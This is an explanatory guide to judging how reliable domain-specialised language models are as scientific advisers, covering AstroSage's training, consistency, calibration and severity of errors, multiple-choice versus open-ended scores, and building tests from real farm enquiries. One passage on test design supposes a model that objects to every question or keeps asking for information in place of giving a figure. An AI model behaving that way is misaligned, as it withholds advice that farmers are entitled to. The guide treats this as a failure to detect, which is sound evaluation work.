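# How to evaluate the reliability of domain-specialised language models for scientific advice

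## Specialised models, scientific advice and what reliability means

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and writes answers by repeating that prediction. A domain-specialised language model is trained further on the texts of one scientific field, such as astronomy or soil science. Its developers start from an existing model, called the base model. If that model also has a version tuned to follow instructions, it is fair to treat the tuned version as the base model, since people would otherwise use that version. A general model is a current model made for all subjects, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

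People already ask such systems for advice with practical consequences. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* that Farmer.Chat, a service for smallholder farmers, has handled more than 1.5 million queries in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Their organisation, Digital Green, has since fine-tuned its own model on farming facts that experts had checked.

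### How developers make a specialised model

AstroSage, an astronomy model, is a good example of the process because its developers published the details. In *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024) started with the version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, that has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first continued its pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, on about 250,000 astronomy papers, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and some 800 textbooks.

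The team then fine-tuned the model on question-answer pairs so that it would answer questions rather than merely continue a text. They generated over 11 million pairs automatically from the papers and had a language model score each one for correctness, relevance, overall quality and whether it made sense on its own. They kept the 8.8 million pairs with perfect scores. People checked only a small number of the scores, so some wrong answers may well have ended up in the training data.

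The last step was merging, which combines the parameters of two models of the same design. The team merged its own model, weighted at 75%, with Meta's instruction-tuned version, weighted at 25%, because its own model was still weak in conversation. Meta had done far more instruction tuning than an academic group could afford. To check what merging had added, the team fine-tuned an unmerged copy on unrelated multiple-choice questions in the same format as its astronomy test. This copy scored almost the same as the merged model, which suggests that merging had improved the model's skill at answering questions but added no new astronomy knowledge.

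A model may not recall a text it was trained on. The AstroSage team also trained the model on the titles, dates and first authors of the papers, but it still could not reliably name a paper's first author from its identifier.

Institutions can run a specialised model on their own machines, so unpublished or confidential data need not leave the building. It can also cost less than a general model. For a later AstroSage with 70 billion parameters, *AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of processing the whole astrophysics preprint archive at about $1,000, compared with $10,000 for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Singh and colleagues cut costs by 85% when they replaced GPT-4 with a smaller fine-tuned model. Specialised training can also teach a model the language of the field. Singh and colleagues found that general models tend towards advice like "apply fertilizer appropriately",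 when a rice grower needs to know how much urea to spread per hectare and on which days. Several earlier astronomy models did worse than the models they came from, so whether the extra training improves answers overall needs to be tested case by case.

The larger AstroSage answered 89.0% of 3,846 multiple-choice questions correctly, level with the leading general models of late 2025. But de Haan and colleagues' list of its possible uses includes only factual queries that are "verifiable or low-risk". Farmers, engineers and ministries often need advice on questions that are neither verifiable nor low-risk.

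### What advice adds to a correct fact

Professions that give scientific advice have written down what they expect of it. The Food Standards Agency's *Good practice guidelines for Science Advisory Committees* require the expert committees that advise this British regulator to state the level and type of uncertainty in their advice, their assumptions and any gaps in the data. The committees must also indicate whether the evidence is still changing and how new findings might alter the conclusion, and separate matters within their expertise from matters outside it. The International Certified Crop Adviser's *Certified Crop Adviser (CCA) Code of Ethics* (2016) forbids individual farming advisers from making a recommendation unless they are as well informed as the purpose of the recommendation requires, and it requires them to bring in other specialists.

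Both documents are about human advisers, but their demands also apply to a model in the same role. Good advice fits the asker's case and states the conditions under which it holds, how strong the evidence is, and what would change it. It also warns the asker when a question is beyond the adviser's expertise. Adding reservations does not make up for leaving out this information, and the Food Standards Agency asks for "the minimum caveats consistent with accuracy". CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that indexes the chemical literature, similarly says that the quality of a scientific AI's answer depends on who is asking, why, and what they will do with it, and that a technically accurate answer may be useless without the right caveats.

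A farmer might ask, "My soil test shows pH 5.5. How much lime should I spread?" *Soil pH and liming recommendations for arable and grass systems*, published by AHDB, the British farming levy board, gives a rule for calculating this. The farmer subtracts the measured pH from the target pH and multiplies the result by a "liming factor" for the soil and its use. For crops on sandy soil, the target is 6.7 and the factor is 6, so the answer is (6.7 − 5.5) × 6 = 7.2, which AHDB's table rounds to 7 tonnes per hectare. *The Rothlime app*, a calculator from the English agricultural institute Rothamsted Research, gives similar amounts, but only after the user enters the soil type, land use and liming material. The table below compares an exam answer with an advisory one, using illustrative wording for both.

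| | Exam answer | Advisory answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the case | 7 tonnes per hectare. | What is the soil, and is it under crops or grass? For crops on sand, about 7 tonnes per hectare. For crops on clay, 10. For grass on peat, none. |
| Conditions | | This assumes ground limestone or chalk, worked into the top 20 cm. If stones make up a fifth of the soil, use a fifth less. |
| Strength of the evidence | | These are the standard British recommendations, and a separate calculator gives similar amounts. |
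| What would change it | | A different liming material, or a crop such as sugar beet that needs a higher pH. |
| Limits | | The figures are for the UK. Elsewhere, ask a local adviser. |

The exam answer of 7 tonnes of lime per hectare is correct for one kind of field. Soils with the same pH can need very different amounts of lime because they differ in buffering capacity, which is the amount of lime needed to shift the pH. Teagasc, the Irish farm advisory body, explains that clay and organic matter increase this capacity. A farmer with grass on peat who followed the exam answer would spread 7 tonnes per hectare when the British table recommends none. AHDB warns that too much lime wastes money and can leave crops short of trace elements. A grader with "7 tonnes" on the answer sheet would still mark the reply as correct.

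### Accuracy, consistency, calibration and severity

Most published scores measure only accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance on benchmark tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that reliability is a separate property. It starts from an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, it adds four criteria: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it withstands changes in its input and surroundings, whether its confidence predicts its failures, and how bad the failures are. For a model that gives advice, three properties cover most of these criteria.

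Consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded without changing its meaning. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Princeton comment, scores it from repeated runs. If a model gets a question right in a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on that question is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 when the model is always right or always wrong, and 0 when it is right half the time. For rewordings, the study divides accuracy on the reworded questions by accuracy on the originals. That ratio can mislead, because a model still scores 1 if rewording turns ten of its right answers wrong and ten of its wrong answers right. Applying the first formula to a set of rewordings of each question avoids this problem.

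Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Severity is the harm that would follow if someone acted on a wrong answer.

Two models can have the same accuracy but differ in other ways. Suppose a tester asks two models ten questions about lime, wording each question ten different ways, and each model gets 80 of the 100 answers right.

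| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency | 1.0: always right on eight questions, always wrong on the two about peat | 0.36: right eight times in ten on every question |
| Calibration | Good: 95% confidence on the eight questions, 10% on the two about peat | Poor: 99% confidence on every answer |
| Severity of errors | High: several tonnes of lime where the soil needs none | Low: half a tonne too much or too little |

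Which model is better depends on whether a human adviser reviews low-confidence answers. If an institute passes every such answer to an adviser, Model A's errors never reach a farmer. Otherwise, Model A is more harmful than Model B. Model B's errors are harder to catch, because they could occur on any question and aren't marked as low-confidence, but they do little harm. Researchers at Princeton University make the same distinction between failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, which allow a targeted remedy, and failures that vary from run to run.

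Real models show gaps of this kind. In *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven general models to apply a given equation for the carbon stored in a layer of soil. When one quantity was restated in different units, leaving the amount of carbon unchanged, six of the seven models lost between about 22 and 45 percentage points of accuracy. On soils without stones, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from above 99% to 59.5%. The models had no calculator, and step-by-step reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, so a system with a calculator and more reasoning might do much better. The study also shows that repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. When estimating carbon concentrations, Mistral Medium 3.5 often gave nearly the same figure twenty times and was far off the measured value.

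Evidence so far suggests that gains in accuracy do not bring equal gains in these properties. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets of tests. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but their combined score for reliability rose only a little. Calibration improved noticeably, while consistency hardly improved at all. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which is relevant here because many specialised models are small. However, the models used tools to do web research and customer service tasks, and one of the two sets had only 26 tasks. Although the results cannot be used to predict how a soil-science model will behave, they are a good reason to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

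Severity is the property that an average hides most easily. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI systems that act on a user's behalf are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and Rabanser and colleagues keep harm out of their combined score for that reason. Medicine has gone furthest in measuring severity. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of clinical consultations that records how often an AI recommendation could harm a patient and how badly, with "do nothing" as one of the comparisons. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), recommendations from 20 language models and 4 clinical tools carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The proportions may differ in other sciences, but the lime example also fails by omission, because the number is right and the damage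 comes from the missing question about the soil.

### Turning "reliable" into a claim that a test can refute

"The model is reliable" is too vague to test. A testable claim must name the users, the questions, the error rate, the severity of the errors counted, and the alternative to the model. One such claim is "When farm advisers in this region ask about liming in their own words, at most 2% of the model's answers would reduce yield if followed, which is no higher than the rate for the printed table they use now."

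Each part matters to the result. An adviser who knows the soils will catch errors that a new farmer would act on. Princeton University suggests that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system whose output a person reviews but inadequate for one that works alone. The questions in the test have to match the questions in the claim, so a test on liming does not support a claim about pesticides. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) calls this content validity, which is whether an evaluation covers all the relevant cases. The alternative matters because people who don't use the model still get advice elsewhere, perhaps from a general model or a colleague, and that source also makes mistakes. The claim also holds only for the version of the model that was tested. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a draft method in which an organisation builds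 its assessment from its own objectives.

The later steps use an invented example. A soil institute wants to know whether to offer its specialised soil-science model to farm advisers. It puts 200 open-ended questions, five from each of 40 reports, to that model and to its base model. An open-ended question is one the model answers in its own words, with no options shown. Experts judge 110 of the specialised model's answers correct and 120 of the base model's.

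The institute therefore has accuracies of 55% and 60%, and one alternative to its own model. It does not yet know whether the difference is due to chance, how many of its own model's 90 wrong answers sounded certain, or what would have happened to a field if someone had followed them.

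## What a multiple-choice score shows, and why open-ended answers score lower

Developers of specialised models often report multiple-choice scores because a program can grade each answer by checking a single letter. A model that scores 90% on such a test can usually tell the right answer from the few wrong ones listed with it. A farmer who asks how much lime to spread gives the model no list of answers, so it has to produce one itself. Models usually score lower on open-ended questions like this, though the size of the drop varies widely with the model and the kind of question.

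### How the options help

Suppose an exam asks how much lime a sandy soil under crops needs at pH 5.5, and offers 0.7, 7, 17 and 70 tonnes per hectare. A model can choose the right answer, 7, without having learned the British liming rule.

A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. With *m* options, a random guess has a 1/*m* chance of being right. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing, *k* = (*s* − 1/*m*)/(1 − 1/*m*). With four options, a score of 80% corresponds to a *k* of about 73%.

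A model can also eliminate options. If it knows only roughly that farmers spread lime by the tonne rather than the truckload, it can rule out 0.7 and 70. A model that knows 60% of the answers and can narrow the others down to two options will score 80% on average by guessing between them.

The options can also alert a model to a mistake, and a farmer's question comes without them. A model that forgets to subtract the pH from the target and multiplies 5.5 by 6 gets 33, finds no such option and tries again. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that models typically worked out an answer first, and if it was not on the list they started over or went through the options one by one.

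Finally, the list of options shows what kind of answer the examiner wants, including its unit and precision, and guarantees that one of them is right. An adviser has no such guarantee and may first need to ask about the soil, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

### Cues in the wording of the options

Some questions can be answered from the options alone. The right option may be the odd one out, or the wrong ones may share a style. To measure this, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions not used in training. On MMLU, a widely used test with questions from human exams in many subjects, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

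A language model wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and these seem to have been easy to recognise, although more options should make guessing harder. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, the figure was 61%. This matters for specialised fields, where experts are scarce and developers therefore often have a language model turn the literature into test questions.

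The 41% measures how well the trained classifier could answer from the options alone, not how much of a model's MMLU-Pro score comes from cues. A model that sees the question may not use them, and the same Qwen model scored only 23% from the options alone without special training. But a better classifier might find cues that this one missed.

### The same questions with and without options

To measure how much the options help a model, a tester has to ask the same questions with and without them. Chandak and colleagues did this with the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. For each question, they compared the multiple-choice result with the program's grading of the free answer. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the share of questions on which two methods agree and *P*ₑ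 is the share on which they would agree by chance. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Multiple choice had an agreement score of 0.26. If both methods passed half of the answers, this would mean they agreed on 63% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option but gave a wrong answer when it had to write its own. When a small language model compared the free answers with a reference answer, the agreement score was 0.97.

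The team also showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. This brought the overall score to about 50%, close to the 52% from free answers, but agreement was still only 0.43. A multiple-choice test can therefore give about the right average but misidentify which questions a model can answer, which is a serious weakness for an institute that wants to know which topics are safe.

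Removing the answer options also changed how the models ranked. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, some small commercial models rose and several downloadable models fell. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

The electricity industry has a test closer to practical advice. EPRI, a non-profit energy research organisation, had 94 experts write more than 2,100 questions on 35 topics. EPRI (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on average when models had to answer in their own words. Slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) give the scores of four general models. EPRI ran each model three times, reported the median score and gave hard questions three times the weight of easy ones.

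| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

With web search, the multiple-choice questions did not distinguish the four models, but their scores on the open-ended questions differed by up to 15 points. Grok 4 had the highest score on multiple choice without search and the lowest on open-ended questions. Guessing explains little of the drop from multiple-choice to open-ended scores. If the questions had four options each, correcting for guessing would lower a score of 88% only to 84%.

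However, part of the drop may come from the choice of questions, because EPRI (2026) reworded only some of the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, and those may have been harder than the rest. The models tested have also been superseded. EPRI now adds newer ones to a live page, *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, which still lists the difficulty of open-ended answers among its main findings. EPRI plans to test a specialised model of its own next.

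SDABench, a test of scientific data analysis, covers newer models and allows a cleaner comparison, because every question has both a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) also sorted the questions by what a model has to do with a dataset. The table gives the average scores of five commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column gives the multiple-choice scores after the correction for guessing.

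| Task | Open-ended | Multiple choice | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the measurements | 91% | 92% | 89% |
| Test a claim about a wider phenomenon | 56% | 72% | 63% |
| Look for patterns | 48% | 44% | 26% |
| Predict unseen values | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Estimate the effect of an intervention | 37% | 47% | 30% |
| Explain the process behind a result | 34% | 77% | 69% |
| All tasks | 50% | 64% | 52% |

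Overall, guessing could account for nearly the whole 14-point gap, but the gap varied widely between tasks. When the task was to explain the process behind a result, providing options raised scores by 43 points, far more than guessing could. Models found it much easier to recognise a plausible mechanism on a list than to construct one. Advisers face a similar task when a grower asks why a crop is turning yellow.

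When the task was to look for patterns, the models did slightly worse with options than without them. The way SDABench builds its wrong options may partly explain this. A program creates each one by changing one part of the correct analysis, for instance by swapping two variables. A model that makes the same mistake will find its wrong answer among the options and choose it, with nothing to signal the error. Such a model isn't guessing, so the correction for guessing subtracts too much from its score. Shi and colleagues suggest that options can lead models into superficial pattern matching. They also warn against comparing the two formats directly, because guessing gives 25% on multiple choice, and they treat the open-ended score as the main one.

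### What happens to specialised models

SDABench also includes two fine-tuned versions of the small Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning raised the better one's score from 5% to 55% on open-ended questions and from 25% to 62% on multiple choice. It ranked fourth of the 15 models on open-ended questions and fifth on multiple choice, so its advantage over most other models did not depend on having answer options to choose from. But Shi and colleagues had trained it on other questions from the same benchmark, built from the same templates. An institute's users will also ask questions that don't follow those templates.

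In *ECG-LLM*, Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) show what can happen when the questions become less familiar. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on question-answer pairs that a language model had extracted from the literature on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), then ranked seven models or versions of models by four methods. The table shows the ranks of the fine-tuned model, its base model and Claude Sonnet 3.7, a general model of the time. Equal ranks mean either that the difference was too small to tell from chance or that the medians of several rankings were equal.

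| Method | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Similarity of wording to a reference answer | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Grading by a judge model | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Grading by a cardiologist | 3 | 3 | 1 |

On 534 expert-checked multiple-choice questions, the fine-tuned model scored 88.2%, compared with 81.5% for its base model and 81.7% for Claude. But on 40 complex questions, many of which asked for lists or for the relationships between several features, the cardiologist found more completely wrong answers from the fine-tuned model than from its base model. A team that looked only at the multiple-choice scores would have missed this and concluded that the fine-tuned model was the best adviser of the three.

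The format may not be the only reason for these results. The multiple-choice questions were written by a language model from the same literature as the training data, while the cardiologist wrote the last set independently, in a different style and with harder wording. The fine-tuned model therefore lost its lead as the questions became less like its training data and also stopped offering answer options. The ranking on the cardiologist's set is also the least certain, because it depends on one grader and only 50 questions (the 40 complex ones and ten simple factual ones). Still, real users' questions are likely to resemble the cardiologist's more than the training data.

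### The astronomy results and what they can show

The same problem affects a pair of results in astronomy. In 2024, AstroSage, a model with 8 billion parameters, answered 80.9% of 4,425 multiple-choice questions correctly. De Haan and colleagues reported 80.4% for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and 72.9% for the Llama model they had started from. Two astronomers from the team scored about 68% on a sample, spending about 30 seconds on each question without looking anything up. The team later removed or revised questions that depended on details of a particular paper. On the 3,846 that remained, they reported 81.9% for AstroSage and 85.1% for GPT-4o, so AstroSage was no longer level with GPT-4o.

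*Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 204 open-ended problems from the US astronomy Olympiad, a competition for school students. A judge model compared each answer with the official solution and gave it 1 point, half a point or nothing. The small AstroSage averaged 0.10 points per problem, the version with 70 billion parameters averaged 0.33, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71. Nine of the 14 models had also taken the multiple-choice test. The table shows four of those nine, the two AstroSage models and two versions of GPT-OSS, a general model from OpenAI that anyone can download.

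| Model | Multiple choice, from the literature | Open-ended Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B | 89.0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.7% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.0% | 0.33 |
| AstroSage 8B | 81.9% | 0.10 |

The two tests differ in content as well as format, so AstroSage's lower score on the open-ended test does not show that answer options had inflated its multiple-choice score. The multiple-choice questions came from review articles and mainly test recall. Letting models reason step by step did not raise most of their scores. The Olympiad problems require derivations and calculations, such as finding the radius of an "atom" in which gravity alone holds an electron and a neutron together. AstroSage's developers acknowledged in 2024 that the small model was weak at calculations and multi-step reasoning. The Olympiad instructions also called for concise answers with only the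 essential reasoning, which may have held back models that need to write out their working.

The drop from 82% to 0.10 therefore combines the effects of format and content, and these numbers can't separate the two. Lama and colleagues also have 301 multiple-choice questions from the same Olympiad, which they are keeping for a later study. These will match the open-ended questions more closely in subject and source, but they are different questions, from the competition's first round. Asking AstroSage the literature questions again without the options would test the effect of format directly.

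The comparison is still useful for choosing a model. Someone who needed a model for astronomical calculations and chose by the multiple-choice score would have picked AstroSage 70B over GPT-OSS 120B, even though GPT-OSS 120B scored about twice as high on the Olympiad problems. That would have been a mistake whether the tests ranked the models differently because of their format or their content.

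### Where multiple choice is still useful

Multiple choice works well as a first screen. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25% on SDABench's multiple-choice questions, the same as guessing, and 5% on the open-ended ones. An institute has little reason to spend its experts' time on such a model. A high score is a much weaker reason to trust a model than a chance-level score is to reject one, as the power-sector results show. Because some models do worse on certain tasks when given answer options, the screen should reject only models that score close to chance, not those a few points behind the others.

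A program can also grade thousands of multiple-choice answers without error, so an institute can test a model on every soil type and crop in its region and see where it is weak. An open-ended test of that size would need a judge model, and experts to check the judge. Multiple choice saves this work, but it doesn't reduce computing costs. When Chandak and colleagues ran 17 models in both formats, open-ended testing cost about the same as multiple choice or less, even with grading included, because the models wrote longer answers when they were given options.

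A third use of multiple-choice scores is to track a model across versions. If developers ask the same questions after each round of training, the options give the model much of the same help each time, so a sudden fall in the score is a sign that something has gone wrong. Multiple-choice tests revealed the decline in the early astronomy models. A rise is harder to interpret, because training can also teach a model to use the cues in the options.

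Multiple-choice scores can also help check open-ended scores. A judge model might mark an answer correct when it is vague or names several possibilities at once. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest reporting both scores, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only when a judge model grades it.

### Measuring the gap on one's own questions

An institute that already has multiple-choice questions can measure how much the options help its own model. The procedure has five steps.

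1. Remove the options and repair the wording. "Which of these rates is suitable?" has no answer without the list, so the question must state the soil, the crop and the unit. The multiple-choice version should use the repaired wording too, or the comparison will also measure the effect of the rewording.

2. Filter out the questions that nobody could answer without the options, or that have several right answers. Chandak and colleagues had two people rate each question on both points and kept only those that both accepted. This removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and engineering, because questions in law, psychology and history less often had a single answer. In soil science, lime calculations would probably survive while questions about the choice of cover crop would not. The institute should record what it lost from each topic, since the result applies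 only to what is left. It can save some questions by listing every acceptable answer.

3. Put the remaining questions to the model in both formats, with the same settings and with the options in random order. The multiple-choice score must come from these questions only. A score on the full original set would bring back the problem of the astronomy comparison.

4. Run a control in which the model sees the options without the question. A score well above chance means that the options contain cues. With a few hundred questions there are too few to train a classifier as Chandak and colleagues did, so this control will probably miss some of them.

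5. Compare the two formats question by question, and have experts read the answers that were right only when the options were present.

Suppose that the soil institute in the invented example also has a set of exam questions with four options each, and that 240 of them survive the filter. Its specialised model gives these results, which are invented too:

| | Right without options | Wrong without options | Total |
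|---|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 148 | 44 | 192 |
| Wrong with options | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Total | 156 | 84 | 240 |

The model scores 80% with options and 65% without, a gap of 15 points. In the control, it picks the right option 34% of the time without seeing the question. This figure can replace the 25% in the correction for guessing because it includes the help from cues. The corrected score is (0.80 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or about 70%. Guessing and cues could then explain about 10 of the 15 points. The other 5 would come from other kinds of help, such as eliminating options or rejecting a wrong answer because it is not listed. This division is rough because the formula assumes that a model has either full knowledge of an answer or none.

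The 44 questions in the top row are more useful to the institute than the percentages. If the experts find that most of the model's free answers to them contain arithmetic or unit errors, giving it a calculator may close much of the gap. A calculator will not help if the model has recommended lime for soils that need none. Following that advice could damage fields, and this risk would not have been apparent from the 80% score.

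## Building a test from the questions people ask

An exam question is still one that an examiner chose, even after its multiple-choice options are removed. Farmers and advisers ask vaguer questions, including some that rest on a mistaken assumption and some that nobody can answer. To find out how a model handles these, an institute has to collect real questions, establish the right answers, and keep both out of the model's training data.

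### Deciding what to measure

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance, known as AI 800-2, that begins with the objectives of an evaluation. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. This guide from nine countries and the European Union advises evaluators to first decide why they are testing, then define what they are measuring and leaving out, and then justify their choice of questions. It is written for people who use existing tests, but the same order suits an institute that writes its own.

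The soil institute in the invented example could measure what share of farm advisers' questions about liming, nutrients and soil structure its model answers well enough to act on. It includes questions about pesticides and animal health only to check whether the model recognises that they are outside its field.

The institute then has to define its population of questions, meaning all the questions the result should apply to. Here that is every soil question the region's farm advisers would ask the model in a year. Nobody has such a list, so the institute must use substitutes, all of which are biased.

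| Source | Too many | Too few |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of an existing chat service | Questions that users have learned the service can handle | Questions from people who avoid such services |
| Help-desk records | Problems that callers could not solve alone | Simple questions that people look up |
| Enquiries to experts | Difficult and expensive problems | Routine questions |
| Questions generated from papers | Findings that researchers thought worth publishing | Practical, incomplete or mistaken questions |

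### Drawing the sample

Staff should remove names and farm locations from the enquiries but keep the wording, including spelling mistakes and local units, because the model will have to handle them in use. They then label each enquiry by topic, difficulty and what could happen if someone followed a wrong answer, and draw questions at random within each group.

The test should include a larger share of rare but serious problems than real enquiries do, or there will be too few to learn from. To correct for this in the overall score, the institute must multiply the model's accuracy in each group of questions by that group's share of real enquiries and add up the results. Suppose one enquiry in ten could lead to serious damage, but such enquiries make up half of the test. A model that gets 80% of the routine questions and 50% of the serious ones right scores 65% on the test, but it would be right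 on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% of real enquiries. The institute should report the 50% accuracy on serious questions alongside the overall score.

Experts should judge how difficult each question is, for instance by whether a new adviser could answer it from memory, with a handbook, or not at all. Selecting questions because a particular model gets them wrong would bias the test against that model. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and did not remove the ones that AI could solve, because they wanted a representative test rather than a collection of AI failures.

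To write the 200 questions, the institute's staff took enquiries that its own reports could answer, chose 40 of those reports, and picked five enquiries for each. A report therefore supports the answer to every question. But a report that staff rarely need counts as much in the test as one they use every day. The test also excludes enquiries that no report answers, so the institute needs a second set of questions to cover them.

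### Questions generated from papers

Many developers have a language model write the questions instead. For *MSQA*, a test in materials science, Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) sorted 50,000 papers into ten clusters by topic and took 300 from each. GPT-4o summarised the abstracts and wrote questions from the summaries. This method is inexpensive, spreads the questions across the field and supplies a source for every answer.

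It also produces questions that few people would ask. One of the 1,757 questions is about how clumps of a fluorescent compound rearrange as the liquid around them shrinks to less than a micrometre, which hardly anyone would think to ask without having read the paper. Nearly half of the questions are about how a material's structure affects its properties. Only 93, or about 5%, are about failure and degradation, although a failed part is surely a common reason to consult an expert. The wording of GPT-4o's first true-or-false questions also tended to give away the answer, which was too often "true".

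Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, warn that generated tests often differ from how people use a system, and that a model may do well only because the test resembles its training data. Their own test has 24,883 questions about a university, of which about 11% came from FAQs and public forums. They also compared the topics of their questions with those of their source documents and generated more questions to fill the gaps. The soil institute could likewise generate questions on important topics that rarely come up in enquiries, such as a new contaminant. It should report the scores on these generated questions separately.

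### Questions that exams leave out

Exam questions normally have one right answer and contain everything needed to find it. The table gives invented examples of questions that don't.

| Kind | Question | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | How much gypsum should I spread to raise my soil from pH 5.5 to 6.5? | Explains that gypsum supplies calcium and sulphur but does not neutralise acidity, and suggests lime. |
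| Missing information | How much phosphate does my wheat need? | Asks for the soil test result, the expected yield and whether the farmer removes the straw. |
| Disputed answer | Will giving up ploughing increase the carbon in my soil? | Says that carbon usually rises near the surface, that studies which sample deeper often find little or no overall gain, and that researchers disagree about the size of the effect. |
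| Recently changed answer | How much sulphur does the institute recommend for oilseed rape? (It raised the rate last spring.) | Gives the new rate and mentions that it replaced an older one. |
| Just outside the field | My soil is high in molybdenum. How much copper should I give my sheep? | Explains that molybdenum can reduce the copper that sheep absorb, warns that too much copper can kill them, and refers the farmer to a vet without suggesting a dose. |
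| No known answer | If I sow cover crops every winter, how much carbon will this field hold in 2060? | Says that nobody can give a reliable figure, explains what it depends on, and suggests how to monitor the field. |

Most of these questions need an ordinary counterpart. A model that objected to everything would do well on questions with false premises, so the test should also ask how much ground limestone would raise the pH. A second version of the wheat question should include the soil test, the yield and what happens to the straw. A model that still asks for more information instead of giving a figure fails that version.

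The institute should score each kind of question separately and include enough questions of each kind to make the score reliable. With a single average, good results on ordinary questions could hide the fact that a model readily tells farmers how much copper to feed their sheep.

### Writing the reference answers

Two experts should answer each question without seeing each other's answer or any model's. They can look things up, as a careful adviser would. If their answers differ, a third expert decides between them. If the third expert finds good support for both, the question belongs with the disputed ones, and the reference answer should describe the disagreement.

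For each question, the institute should record the agreed answer, any acceptable alternatives or range of values, the conditions a reply must mention, the source and its edition, and the date the experts checked the answer. The date matters because an undated answer can become wrong, or may have been wrong all along without anyone noticing. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a test question that asks which African country produces the most cocoa. The only accepted answer is Ghana, although Côte d'Ivoire has been the largest producer for decades and the question doesn't specify an earlier period.

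Writing answers this way is slow, and developers often take shortcuts. Cheung and colleagues had three language models answer each question and GPT-4o combine the results. Two doctoral students then checked 50 of the 1,757 answers and found that about 93% were correct, relevant and coherent. If that rate held for the whole set, about 125 reference answers would be faulty.

Experts also make mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues graded GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, they at first marked several of its answers wrong. The physicists who had supplied the problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

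Older tests have the same problem on a larger scale. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. Every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol at these questions had been marked wrong. They found a faulty question or reference answer in 86 cases, a grading error in 4, and a real mistake by the model in the other 8.

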